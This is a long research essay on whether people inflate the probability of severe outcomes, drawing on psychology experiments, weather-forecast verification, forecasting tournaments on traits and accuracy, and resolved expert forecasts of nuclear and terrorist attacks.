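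But natural selection acts on what an animal does. If the chance of a lion is 1%, an animal that senses this correctly and runs at 1% behaves the same as one that senses 50% and runs at 50%. The evolutionary argument therefore predicts over-alarm, but not whether it comes from an inflated belief or a low threshold for acting. The difference matters when someone has to state a probability for other people to use, because an inflated belief would make that probability too high.

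Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010) argue in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* that strong fear distorts people's response to a risk, leading them to neglect probabilities and exaggerate the benefits of precautions. On this account, a frightened person could give a good estimate and then ignore it.

High stakes might also improve estimates. Newton discusses the philosopher Jennifer Nagel's idea that anxiety about being wrong leads people to gather more information and reason more carefully when a mistake would have serious consequences. Fear that works this way makes forecasters better informed without necessarily raising their estimates.

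### The severity effect

To test whether severity changes the stated probability itself, researchers need events that differ in how bad they are but not in how likely they are. Real events are a poor test because very bad ones tend to be rarer, and people overestimate the probability of rare events anyway. Harris gives the example of radiographers who overestimated the chance that a growth was malignant. Their error could come from fear of cancer or from the rarity of malignant growths.

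Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, avoided this problem by showing people the probability. Online volunteers saw grids of more than 2,000 coloured cells, each standing for an apple tree, with the bad trees in yellow. Some volunteers were told that the bad apples were fatally poisonous, and others that they were merely sour. They all estimated the chance that a farmer's daughter picking at random would choose a bad apple. Each volunteer did this for three grids, in which bad trees made up less than 5%, half, and more than 90% of the total.

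The volunteers who read about poison gave higher estimates from identical grids. Judging by the published statistics, the gap was about five percentage points in the first experiment (73 people analyzed) and about three points in each of two larger repeats. Severity accounted for 9%, 4% and 2% of the variation between people in the three experiments. So the effect is real but small, at least for ordinary probabilities. A three-point gap would matter a great deal for an event with a 1% chance, but these experiments can't show whether the gap stays that large for such rare events, because the answer scale moved in steps of five points.

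Harris then tried a different story, in which a bomber running out of fuel had to drop its bomb. Volunteers judged from a map whether the bomb would land in a river or on the ground beside it, which was either a crowded city or empty fields. Severity made no difference to the judgments of 61 people, or of 110 in a second version. These two experiments appear in Harris's thesis but not in the 2009 paper.

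Harris explained the difference with an idea in Weber's *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights* (1994), that people shade their estimates away from the mistake with worse consequences. Underestimating the chance that you have caught meningitis from a colleague could kill you, while overestimating it leads to some worry and a trip to the doctor. With a cold, the two mistakes are about equally bad. But a mistaken estimate does harm only if somebody can act on it. The farmer could still keep the daughter out of the orchard, but nobody could do anything about the bomb.

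Two further experiments tested this. In one, 192 people all read the poison story. Some were told that the farmer had run out of ways to keep the girl away. Others were told that the farmer was considering an electric fence, which might hurt her, and wanted their estimate to help decide. The second group's estimates were about three points higher. In the other experiment, 205 people judged the chance that debris from air force training would fall on dry land, described as either a town or wasteland. Severity raised the estimates when the air force was still choosing a site and had asked for advice, but not when the site was already fixed. This experiment provides weaker evidence because the difference between those two results was not statistically significant.

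Harris argues that fear cannot explain this pattern, because fear usually goes with a lack of control and so should have raised estimates most when the farmer was helpless. The severity effect therefore seems to differ from the rise in estimates among frightened Americans after September 2001. Even a calm person could show the severity effect if they knew that someone would rely on their estimate.

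Stating a higher probability than one's best estimate can make sense when the probability is uncertain and underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of an accident lies between 0% and 10%, with every value equally plausible. Stating the middle value, 5%, gives the best expected Brier score. But if each point of underestimation does nine times as much damage as each point of overestimation, the best number to state is 9%, because the true chance is nine times as likely to lie below 9% as above it, which offsets the difference in damage. If the forecaster knew that the chance was 5%, the best number would be 5% regardless of that difference. The incentive to inflate therefore grows with uncertainty, which is greatest for catastrophes that have never happened.

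A forecaster who states 9% for this reason may still believe the probability is 5%. The experiments recorded only stated probabilities, so they can't show that severity changed anyone's belief.

Other explanations have done less well. Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking*, proposed that high stakes of any kind arouse people, who then mistake the arousal for a sign that the event is likely. De Molière and Harris (2016) could not reproduce the results in *Conceptual and direct replications fail to support the stake-likelihood hypothesis*, and their pooled analysis favoured no effect. De Molière also found evidence for the lopsided-cost account in *Interdependence of utility and probability estimates*.

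The severity effect has mostly replicated, although Harris was involved in much of the testing. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, gave 389 Americans two new stories. In one, a container dropped from the air might land where it would poison a city's water or merely alter its taste. In the other, two or more sixes in four rolls of a die would cost someone $100 or nothing. People again gave higher probability estimates when the outcome was bad. The team then approached 200 people on a London campus and described a game in which a player draws four times from a bag of six counters, returning the counter each time. When drawing the red counter would lose the player a real £5 note, people put the chance of drawing it at 46% on average, against 37% when nothing was at stake. A follow-up with 189 people in the analysis found no overall severity effect,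 though people did think the loss was more likely when the money was their own.

It isn't obvious what decision anyone could still make about the counters or the container, so these results fit the lopsided-cost account less neatly than the orchard does. They also show that a higher estimate can be more accurate. The true chance of drawing the red counter at least once is 52%, and the people with money at stake gave estimates closer to that. But the true chance of two or more sixes is 13% and the average answer was 23%, so any upward push there made estimates less accurate.

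### Wishful thinking and optimism

Wishful thinking would push estimates the other way, making bad outcomes seem less likely and good ones more likely. Harris describes a 1965 experiment in which Pruitt and Hoge showed people 24 flashes from two lights and asked how likely one of the lights was to flash next. People gave higher probabilities when they stood to win more money from that flash and lower ones when they stood to lose more. But participants may have doubted that an experimenter would take their money. In a larger set of experiments, Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu found wishful thinking in only about 30% of some 1,300 judgments. Harris also ran four studies with good outcomes and found no effect.

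Unrealistic optimism, the tendency to think oneself safer than the average person, has seemed much better established. Since Neil Weinstein's work in 1980, researchers have usually asked people to compare their own risk with the average person's on a scale from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). If nobody is biased, the answers should apparently average zero, but for bad events they usually average less.

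Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn showed in 2011 that people with no bias at all can produce this result. Take lung cancer, which about 6% of people in Britain get, and imagine that everyone knows their own future. The 6% who will get it circle +3. The other 94% are safer than average, so they might circle −1. The average answer is

0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76,

which looks like optimism although everyone has told the truth. To balance the others, the unlucky 6% would have to circle a number above 15, and the scale stops at 3. Small samples make things worse, because they will more often contain too few of the unlucky people than too many.

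This weakens the comparison with people of the same age and sex, in which Barsky and Ahern's patients seemed mildly optimistic. Most people have a below-average risk of a rare illness, so such a comparison is weak evidence of whether a group is too optimistic or too pessimistic.

Harris and Hahn's argument also predicts that people will seem pessimistic about rare good events, since most people will miss out on them. Harris and colleagues found this in their 2017 paper. People's beliefs about how common an event was explained 58% of the variation in their comparisons across events, and how much they wanted it to happen added nothing. The team also told 95 students about a hospital where some beds carried a deadly infection, and showed them a grid of clean and infected beds. Some students estimated their own chance of getting an infected bed, and their estimates were no lower than those other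 students gave for a fellow student.

All this undermines the usual evidence that most people are unrealistically optimistic about risk, but it does not prove that nobody is. People making estimates from a grid have little chance to reassure themselves as they might about real dangers, for example by dwelling on their healthy habits.

### Weather forecasters and the cost of a miss

*Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* (Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 363 weather professionals and trainees from Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Vietnam. Each participant read a description of an expected impact and its percentage chance, then marked a warning on a grid with four levels of likelihood and four of severity. Because the grid recorded severity separately, participants had no need to express it through the likelihood rating.

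In the main study, forecasters in Indonesia and Vietnam chose higher likelihood levels for severe impacts than for minor ones with the same stated chance. Those in Malaysia and the Philippines did not do so reliably, and an earlier pilot had found the effect in the Philippines but not in Indonesia. When the researchers used the forecasters' own ratings of severity, the link between severity and likelihood appeared in all four countries. Most of the forecasters seemed unaware of it, and 71% reported that they would never raise the likelihood in the example they saw.

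The effect may not be a distortion. Severe impacts are rarer, and a 40% chance may deserve the label "high" for a rare event but not for a common one. The effect could also reverse for the highest-level warnings, because they are expensive and disruptive and forecasters therefore have a reason to hold back.

The best-known example of inflated forecasts is for rain. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared 14 months of the American broadcaster's forecasts for 42 places with actual rainfall. The channel's same-day forecasts gave a 20% chance of rain nearly 5,000 times, but it rained only 5.5% of those times. Forecasts between 40% and 90% were about right. Forecasting 20% when the true figure is 5.5% raises the average Brier score from 0.052 to 0.073.

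Curry (2012), in *The weatherman is not a moron*, quotes the statistician Nate Silver, who explains that forecasters overstate the chance of rain because viewers shrug off a wrong forecast of rain but curse the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the Weather Channel, told Silver that with unbiased forecasts "we'd probably be in trouble."

Rose had also helped Bickel and Kim understand how the channel made its forecasts, and their paper gives a more mundane explanation. The channel's meteorologists changed the description of the weather, say from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and software then adjusted the percentages to match. The software counted anything up to 29% as dry and seems to have treated all those percentages as nearly the same. Both explanations may be right, since the software could have created the bias and concern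 about ruined picnics could have removed any reason to fix it. But the case is weaker evidence than its fame suggests that the consequences of a miss are enough by themselves to raise professionals' forecasts.

The human forecasters also added considerable skill. Forecasts for seven or more days ahead, which the computers produced almost unaided, were much worse than those that people had edited. Anyone could learn to read the channel's 20% as about 5%, because there were thousands of forecasts to check.

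### Counting the caution twice

Some people openly defend inflating probabilities, arguing that the public may not grasp how bad an event would be and that a higher number may be the only way to get its attention. Liefgreen and colleagues add that no forecaster is perfectly calibrated, so leaning towards the safer mistake can be a rational response to uncertainty. They still think well-calibrated forecasts would be best in an ideal world, because the people who use a forecast differ in when they ought to act.

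People who use a forecast may already have allowed for the cost of a miss. A town that can buy a $1 million barrier against a possible $100 million flood should do so if the chance of a flood is above 1%, and that low threshold already accounts for the cost of a miss. Suppose the true chance is 0.4%, but a forecaster who worries about misses multiplies it by five and announces 2%. A thousand such towns would then spend $1 billion to prevent about four floods that would have cost $400 million, leaving them $600 million worse off than if the forecaster had said 0.4%.

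Inflating the probability can't improve the decisions of users who follow the rule. Raising it from 0.4% to 2% changes the decision only for towns with thresholds between those two numbers, and buying is a mistake for all of them. Towns with lower thresholds would have bought anyway, and those with higher thresholds still won't buy.

Inflating a forecast can help users who don't follow the rule. Suppose a council could buy its barriers for $200,000, which makes its threshold 0.2%, but it treats any chance below 1% as zero. It will wrongly ignore an honest forecast of 0.4% and rightly act on an inflated 2%. This is the strongest case for inflating, but the forecaster would do better to say that the chance is 0.4% and that the barriers are worth buying at any chance above 0.2%. That encourages the council to act just as much, without misleading the other towns.

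People who discover that a forecaster inflates probabilities will start to discount that forecaster's numbers. A town that has learned to divide them by five may do the same to another forecaster's uninflated 2% estimate, treat it as 0.4%, and fail to buy protection when it should.

Caution can also accumulate as an estimate passes from person to person. If an analyst, a supervisor and an agency each in turn double a 0.4% estimate to be safe, a minister receives 3.2% and may add a further margin. The weather professionals did something similar by themselves. They raised the likelihood of severe impacts in their own warnings, and again gave higher figures for severe impacts when they translated warnings back into percentages.

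Overestimating a risk does the most harm when a precaution is expensive enough that the inflated estimate changes the decision. If a measure costs a hundred-thousandth of the loss it would prevent, it is worth taking at any probability above 0.001%, so estimates of 0.4% and 2% both easily justify it.

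## Which traits predict forecasting accuracy?

Forecasting tournaments are a good way to test whether temperament affects accuracy, because the organizers collect probabilities from hundreds of people and score everyone once the outcomes are known. Tournaments also remove most of the reasons for deliberate caution, since a Brier score penalizes a miss and a false alarm equally. Mellers and colleagues point out that intelligence analysts, by contrast, lean towards raising alarms after critics blame them for missing an attack, as after September 2001, and towards reassurance after critics blame them for a false alarm, as over Iraq's weapons.

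Several tournaments gave their forecasters psychological tests before the questions opened. The tests covered intelligence, knowledge and thinking style in detail, but covered anxiety much less.

### Doomsters, foxes and hedgehogs

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the first large study of this kind and published it in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. The project ran for almost twenty years, and Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on subjects such as the stability of multi-ethnic states and the risk of war (*Forecasting tournaments*, 2014). A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or gaining at the next election, and the expert divided ten points among them.

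In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book, Collins reports that the experts barely beat a rule that gave every outcome a one-third chance. They did worse than simple formulas that assumed recent trends would continue, but far better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates. Experts with more years of experience were no more accurate, and experts gained little accuracy from forecasting in their own field.

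Tetlock also compared experts by outlook. "Boomsters" expected human ingenuity to keep the world growing richer, while "doomsters" expected growth to run into its limits. Neither group forecast much more accurately than the other. This is the closest the study came to testing pessimism, but believing a gloomy theory about the world is different from having a gloomy temperament.

Style of reasoning mattered much more. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's division of thinkers into hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and foxes, who know many small things and piece together conflicting evidence. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination. Extreme opinions hurt accuracy most among hedgehogs, especially when they made long-range forecasts in their own field. So a doomster who explains everything by one theory of collapse is likely to forecast badly, and so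 is a boomster who explains everything by markets.

Foxes also changed their minds more after surprises. Tetlock compared how far experts revised their estimates with how far their own earlier odds implied they should. Foxes made about 59% of the implied revision and hedgehogs 19%. If an estimate should have fallen from 40% to 20%, a typical fox would have lowered it to about 28% and a typical hedgehog to about 36%.

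Some hedgehogs defended their errors as deliberate caution, saying it is better to be safe than sorry. Tetlock adjusted the scores in several ways to allow for this, but none closed the gap with the foxes. Others said the questions covered too short a period for deep trends to show. But the hedgehogs disagreed about what those trends were, so only a few could have been right.

The average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts, and more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs. Averaging worked because their big ideas biased their forecasts in different directions. It would not have helped if they had all shared one theory of how civilization will end.

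One of Tetlock's exercises resembles what people with a worst-case temperament do by habit. He asked experts how likely Canada was to break up, then asked again with the answer split into detailed scenarios involving elections, a Quebec referendum and economic downturns. The probabilities for the simple question added up to 1, as they should, but those for the scenarios added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 for foxes. Imagining each path seems to have made it look likelier. When the experts then had to scale their numbers back to a total of 1, the foxes did not return to their original answers, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level.

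This could distort an estimate of catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster puts a disaster at 10% and no disaster at 90%, then thinks of five separate routes to disaster and gives each 4%, for a total of 20%. "No disaster" is a single outcome, so it stays at 90%. Scaling the total of 110% back to 100% leaves the disaster at about 18%, although the forecaster has learned nothing. If worriers do this constantly, their estimates would rise even if fear had no effect. Tetlock did not test whether worriers do this.

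### The Good Judgment Project

The tournament that Mellers and colleagues analyzed is a better source of numbers. Their team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers, gave them about two hours of tests and then scored their forecasts on world events for two years. To account for some people choosing easier questions, the researchers compared each person's Brier score with everyone else's on the same question.

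Accuracy was a fairly stable skill, so forecasters' traits could potentially predict it. The researchers identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed. The two groups were still more than half a standard deviation apart on the remaining questions.

The table shows how strongly each trait or habit correlated with accuracy. A positive number means that people with more of it tended to forecast better. The table also includes the two seasons of a later tournament that Himmelstein and colleagues studied. They measured accuracy in three ways, so many of their entries are ranges.

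| Trait or habit | Mellers and colleagues, 743 volunteers | Himmelstein and colleagues, 326 volunteers | Himmelstein and colleagues, 547 paid workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.22 | 0.20 to 0.22 | 0.23 to 0.30 |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 | 0.09 to 0.11 | 0.10 to 0.11 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 | 0.15 to 0.20 | 0.00 to 0.04 |
| Need for cognition | not reported | 0.14 to 0.17 | not measured |
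| Thinking like a fox | 0.09 | not measured | not measured |
| Need for closure | −0.03 | not measured | not measured |
| Overconfidence about one's knowledge | not reported | −0.13 to −0.15 | −0.13 to −0.14 |
| Updating forecasts often | 0.49 | not reported | not reported |
| Time spent on each question | 0.30 | not reported | not reported |

These correlations are modest. If intelligence and accuracy both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.22 means that someone in the top half for intelligence has about a 57% chance of being in the top half for accuracy. The correlation for actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to look for and weigh evidence against one's own beliefs, is 0.10, which gives a 53% chance.

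Tetlock's fox and hedgehog distinction did not do much better here, at 0.09. Need for closure, the wish to settle on a firm answer quickly and avoid ambiguity, made almost no difference. That is a little surprising, since Tetlock's experts with a high need for closure were especially prone to exaggerate how far they had beaten chance on long-range forecasts in their own field. But the volunteers were a narrower group than the general public. They scored as well as MIT students on a test that tempts people to give impulsive wrong answers, and nearly two-thirds had some postgraduate training. The effects of traits are harder to detect in a group whose members are all clever and fairly open-minded.

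People's behavior during the tournament predicted accuracy better than their traits beforehand. Intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness together explained about 10% of the variation in accuracy. Training and teamwork explained about 12%, and updating and time spent explained about 29%. All these factors together explained about 41%, though Mellers and colleagues note that the fit would be weaker on new data.

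Updating improves accuracy partly because people know more when they return to a question later. When the researchers scored only people's first forecasts, the effect of updating disappeared, as they expected, while the other links with accuracy remained strong. Updating may also reflect interest in the subject. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (2015) lists motivation and commitment as one of four explanations for the success of the project's best forecasters. The other three are ability, practised skills and a stimulating environment.

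This suggests how worry could improve accuracy. Someone who can't stop thinking about a possible war may check the news every morning and revise the forecast each time. The revisions will help if they follow the evidence, but will only add noise if they follow the worrier's mood, as the Oxford students' estimates did around their examination. Nobody seems to have checked which happens.

### When a track record beats a personality test

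Himmelstein and colleagues used data from a follow-up tournament that the same US intelligence research agency sponsored in 2018 and 2019. In the first season, 1,939 volunteers took the tests, 559 went on to forecast, and 326 made at least five forecasts. Forecasters could choose from 188 questions.

In that season, the differences between forecasters that the researchers had measured in advance explained 14% of the variation in accuracy. Education alone accounted for nearly half of that 14%, which also includes age and gender, so the figure does not measure only personality. Intelligence, thinking style, political knowledge and overconfidence together accounted for only about seven percentage points.

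Thinking style here combined actively open-minded thinking with need for cognition, or enjoyment of effortful thinking. Need for cognition predicted accuracy about as well as open-mindedness did, and both predicted it somewhat less well than intelligence. The Good Judgment Project's volunteers also took a need for cognition scale, but the 2015 paper by Mellers and colleagues has no result for it.

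The researchers measured overconfidence by asking people to answer fifty true-or-false questions about world affairs and say how sure they were of each answer. They subtracted the share of right answers from the average confidence. About 39% of the volunteers were overconfident, 20% were underconfident, and the rest had an average confidence close to their share of right answers. More overconfident people made slightly less accurate forecasts. In the second season, 67% of those who finished the quiz were overconfident, and the correlation with accuracy was about the same.

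The second season used paid workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk website, 398 questions and a shorter set of tests. Traits explained 11% of the variation in accuracy. Intelligence still predicted accuracy, but open-minded thinking no longer did, probably because the questionnaire measured it poorly. The workers' answers were barely consistent across its items (a reliability of 0.24, where 1 is perfect). Education no longer predicted accuracy either, perhaps because few of the workers had degrees.

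Himmelstein and colleagues re-ran their analysis as questions resolved, each time predicting accuracy on later questions. After as few as twenty resolved questions, a forecaster's past accuracy was a better predictor than the traits in both seasons. Among the volunteers, the number of forecasts a person had made was at first a better predictor than their past accuracy, but this reversed after about forty questions. After eighty questions, a model that combined past accuracy, activity and traits explained 57% of the variation in later accuracy.

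Traits are useful when forecasters have no track record yet. In the first season, giving more weight to people whose test results predicted good forecasting cut the error of the crowd's forecast from 0.271 to 0.239 on the 0-to-2 Brier scale. The best method that also used past records reduced it only slightly further, to 0.236. The gain from traits was much smaller among the paid workers, from 0.339 to 0.331. For catastrophes that have never happened, forecasters have no record on the event itself, so whoever collects their estimates has to rely on traits or on their records with other kinds of question.

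### Faster ways to find good forecasters

Waiting for dozens of questions to resolve takes months, so researchers have looked for faster ways to identify skilled forecasters. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) reviewed more than forty measures from over twenty papers and sorted them into five groups. Ranked roughly from most to least predictive of skill, the groups are past accuracy, agreement with other forecasters, behaviour during the tournament, psychological traits, and expertise such as degrees and publications.

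Intersubjective accuracy is skill at predicting what other forecasters will say, or closeness to their average. It can indicate forecasting skill because a crowd's average is usually good, so someone who lands near it without seeing it probably reasons well. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, report that the people closest to the crowd's average were among the top performers, and that researchers can identify them before any event resolves. The drawback for judging worriers is that a person whose estimates run well above the crowd's will score badly even if the crowd is wrong.

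In 2024 the psychologist Mark Himmelstein and colleagues, including Tetlock, published a one-hour test that anyone can take outside a tournament. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, it explains 75% of the variation in forecasters' accuracy, compared with 14% for the 2018 tests, though the figures come from different people answering different questions. The gap suggests that having people do tasks close to forecasting predicts their accuracy much better than asking them to describe how they think. If so, someone choosing experts has little need to judge them by temperament, because an hour-long test would predict their accuracy better.

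The scoring method also affects which traits seem to predict accuracy. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, re-examined 9,694 forecasters on 498 questions from a four-year tournament. They argue that an ordinary Brier score rewards people for waiting until a question becomes easy, and they prefer a score that penalizes errors more heavily as the deadline approaches, because late errors are harder to excuse. Under their scoring, the relationships between accuracy and 29 other variables changed, and the benefits of probability training and teamwork may have disappeared.

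An early alarmist could look like a poor forecaster if every day counts equally, but a respectable one if later days count more. Suppose a question stays open for 100 days and the event never happens. The alarmist gives it a 40% chance for the first 50 days and 5% for the rest. The simple average of the daily penalties is 0.081 on a 0-to-1 scale. If the weight on each day rises steadily from the first day to the last, the penalty falls to about 0.042.

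### The missing test of anxiety

No major tournament appears to have published results linking forecasters' anxiety, worry or neuroticism (the opposite of emotional stability) to their accuracy. Neither the 2015 analysis by Mellers and colleagues nor the 2021 analysis by Himmelstein and colleagues included a scale for any of these traits.

The Good Judgment Project seems not to have tested its forecasters for worst-case temperament. One participant posted the project's feedback on its entry tests, *Survey Results*, which covers political knowledge, political views, need for cognition, need for closure, foxes and hedgehogs, and several puzzles. Of the five broad personality traits that psychologists usually measure, it includes only openness to experience, though two of the sample statements, "I do a thorough job" and "I persevere until the task is finished", sound more like conscientiousness.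 The project could have measured neuroticism, another of the five, with a few more questions.

In *Personality, Cognitive Style, Motivation, and Aptitude Predict Systematic Trends in Analytic Forecasting*, Poore, Forlines and colleagues (2014) gave 927 Americans a long set of personality and aptitude tests and asked them 129 geopolitical questions over a year. The researchers reduced the personality, thinking-style and motivation scales to four dimensions. These predicted accuracy no better than aptitude tests did, and they affected it mainly by making people overconfident or underconfident. Each dimension combines several kinds of trait, so the study can't isolate the effect of emotional stability. But the results suggest that temperament may affect how sure people are more than how much they know.

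Atanasov and Himmelstein include neuroticism in their list of traits that might identify good forecasters. *Computer-Based Prognostic Task Measurements as Indicators of Uncertainty Acceptance* notes that researchers have paid little attention to personality in forecasting. A 2022 tournament on threats to humanity compared more and less worried forecasters, but it distinguished them by their views on those threats rather than by their temperament.

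Intelligence provides some indirect evidence, since it predicted accuracy in every tournament that measured it. *How Personality Traits Relate to Cognitive Abilities*, which pools many studies, finds that neurotic traits generally go with slightly lower ability. Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Is IQ related to the Big Five personality trait "emotional stability"?*, found no relationship, although their questions included "I typically fear for the worst." The disagreement hardly matters here. If neuroticism correlated −0.1 with intelligence, intelligence correlated 0.2 with accuracy, and there were no other connection, neuroticism would correlate −0.02 with accuracy. Detecting that reliably would take about 20,000 forecasters.

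Confidence is a more promising link between temperament and accuracy. Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013) note in *The role of actively open minded thinking* that earlier researchers had found few links between personality and accurate estimates, but that one of them had tied optimism to overconfidence. Overconfident people forecast slightly worse in both of Himmelstein's seasons, and people with more symptoms of anxiety and depression tend to be less confident in their judgments. These findings hint that anxious people might forecast slightly better, at least in a crowd where most errors come from overconfidence. In a crowd that was already underconfident, their lower confidence would make their forecasts worse.

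Need for closure made almost no difference to forecasting accuracy among the Good Judgment Project's volunteers. It includes a dislike of ambiguity, which many worriers share and which might be expected to make them less accurate, but this result doesn't suggest that they forecast either better or worse.

Chains of correlations like these are weak evidence even when each correlation is accurate. If neuroticism correlates −0.1 with intelligence and intelligence correlates 0.2 with accuracy, the correlation between neuroticism and accuracy could still be anywhere from about −0.99 to 0.95. The estimate of −0.02, the product of the two correlations, assumes that temperament is related to accuracy only through intelligence, but worry might well affect effort, confidence and the choice of what to read. The indirect evidence makes a large effect through intelligence unlikely, but we can't tell from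 it whether the overall effect is positive, negative or zero.

Organizers could test the link between worry and accuracy directly, at little expense, by adding the Penn State Worry Questionnaire to the entry tests. With about 800 forecasters, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1. They would also need to score harmful and welcome events separately to tell whether worriers' errors came from pessimism.

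## How have the resolved predictions of threat specialists turned out?

Few tournament volunteers studied dangers for a living, but some people who do have stated how likely a disaster was by a certain date, and many of those dates have passed. Nobody seems to have given these specialists a worry questionnaire, so we can't isolate the effect of temperament on their forecasts. But if people who study threats tend to exaggerate them, their forecasts should have been too high. Most forecasts of terrorism after September 2001 were too high, but forecasts of accidents, epidemics and climate change have often been too low.

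### Attacks that did not come

In late 2004 and early 2005 the US senator Richard Lugar, who had helped set up a programme to secure former Soviet weapons, sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in weapons proliferation and national security. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar 2005) gives the answers of the 85 who replied.

| Event, anywhere in the world | Median, 5 years | Median, 10 years | Average, 10 years | Outcome by early 2015 |
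|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack with a nuclear explosion | 10% | 20% | 29% | None |
| Major biological attack by terrorists, with numerous deaths | 10% | 20% | 33% | None |
| Major chemical attack by terrorists, with numerous deaths | 15% | 15% | 31% | None that clearly fits |
| Dirty bomb that affects a major part of a city | 25% | 40% | 40% | None |
| Countries newly acquiring nuclear weapons | 2 | 4 | 4.0 | One at most |

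The chemical question is the least clear-cut. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* counts 353 incidents and 44 deaths. The death toll is probably too low, since it includes only seven deaths from the 1995 Tokyo sarin attack and most accounts give at least a dozen. No terrorist attack in the survey's ten years clearly fits the question's wording. A sarin attack near Damascus in 2013 killed hundreds of people, but Western governments blamed the Syrian army, and Lugar had asked about terrorists.

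None of the four kinds of attack happened, but that does not prove the group was badly wrong. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance expects it not to happen four times out of five. Lugar put the combined chance of at least one of these attacks at up to 70% over ten years, which left at least a 30% chance that none would happen. Some individuals were plainly wrong, though, including the four of 79 respondents who were certain of a nuclear attack within ten years.

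The question about new nuclear states is a better test because the answers are counts. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, and no other country had followed by 2025. Yet 69 of the 77 people who forecast ten years ahead expected at least two new nuclear states, as did 60 of the 63 who forecast twenty years ahead. The median twenty-year forecast was six. Almost everyone was wrong in the same direction, so averaging their answers could not have corrected the error.

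Lugar did not present the survey as a scientific poll. He had chosen experts whose opinions he valued. Of the 84 who answered a question about spending, 66 thought their country spent too little on preventing proliferation, and none thought it spent too much. High estimates supported the case for more spending, although nothing shows that anyone inflated a number on purpose. As the five-year deadline approached, one respondent wrote in Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009) that the group's findings were pessimistic.

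Some individual experts gave higher numbers. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin told a congressman that the chance of a nuclear explosion in the next year was 20%, though it could be 10%. A specialist writing on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2007) objected that 20% a year comes to nearly 90% over ten years, and suggested a figure about a tenth as high. A chance of 2% a year comes to 18% over ten years, close to the median in Lugar's survey.

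*Terror predictions* (Mueller, 2012) collects dozens of warnings about terrorism. John Mueller, a political scientist and critic of alarm about terrorism, chose the quotations, so they are not a fair sample of what experts thought. In one, from 2004, the former US defence secretary William Perry saw an even chance of a nuclear terrorist strike within six years. In another, from 2003, David Rothkopf reported on a meeting of more than 200 business and government executives, many of them security specialists. Almost three-quarters thought a major terrorist strike on the United States likely before the end of 2004, and none came. Rothkopf had described them as serious people, "not prone to hysteria or panic." If he was right, people can overestimate a threat without having an anxious temperament.

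### The 2013 deadline

The best-known forecast of the period appeared in *World at Risk* (2008), the report of the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism. The US Congress had set up the nine-member commission to study weapons of mass destruction, and its members and staff interviewed more than 250 officials and experts. The members concluded that terrorists would more likely than not use such a weapon somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, unless the world acted "decisively and with great urgency."

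No nuclear attack or mass-casualty biological attack followed. But the forecast set no minimum number of deaths, and in April 2013 a man in Mississippi mailed letters containing ricin, a poison made from castor beans, to President Obama and a senator. The letters harmed nobody, so they are hardly what the commission feared, though a literal reader could count them. That month, prosecutors also charged the surviving Boston Marathon bomber with using a weapon of mass destruction, because American law applies that term to ordinary bombs. Forecasters have to define the event much more tightly if they want it to be clear whether their prediction came true.

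The condition about decisive action makes the forecast even harder to score, because its defenders could say that the world did act. But the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism (2010) repeated the warning a little over a year later, so its members apparently thought too little had changed by then. A critic in the Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism* raised the more basic objection that the commission never explained how it arrived at "more likely than not."

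### Large attacks and small ones

From 2006 to 2008, *Foreign Policy* magazine and the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, regularly surveyed more than 100 security experts. The Center's *How Safe is America from a Terrorist Attack* reports that 79% of the experts in the first survey thought an attack on the scale of September 11 was likely or certain within five years. According to Mueller's list, 41% chose "somewhat likely", 29% "very likely" and 9% "certain". If we read those answers as 60%, 85% and 100%, and the two "unlikely" answers as 35% and 10%, the experts on average gave the attack a chance of about 64%.

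No such attack had occurred by the end of 2011. In 2019 the Council on Foreign Relations noted that there had not been another mass-casualty attack on that scale in more than seventeen years. The experts had become somewhat less pessimistic between surveys. In the Center for American Progress survey that ended in January 2007, 82% expected such an attack within ten years. In the next year's survey, 71% thought one likely or certain (Center for American Progress 2008).

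The same experts did better with smaller attacks. In the survey that ended in January 2007, 76% thought it likely or certain that a US citizen motivated by religious extremism would carry out an attack on American soil within five years. In 2009 an American-born army psychiatrist killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in Texas. In 2008, 85% expected an attack like the Madrid or London train bombings within ten years. In 2016 a gunman who had declared allegiance to Islamic State killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub, close to the 52 killed in the London bombings. The experts were wrong about timing, since 57% had expected an attack on that scale by the end of 2006. They did rate the smaller attack as more likely than the larger one, and it happened first, but they overestimated the rarest and worst event most.

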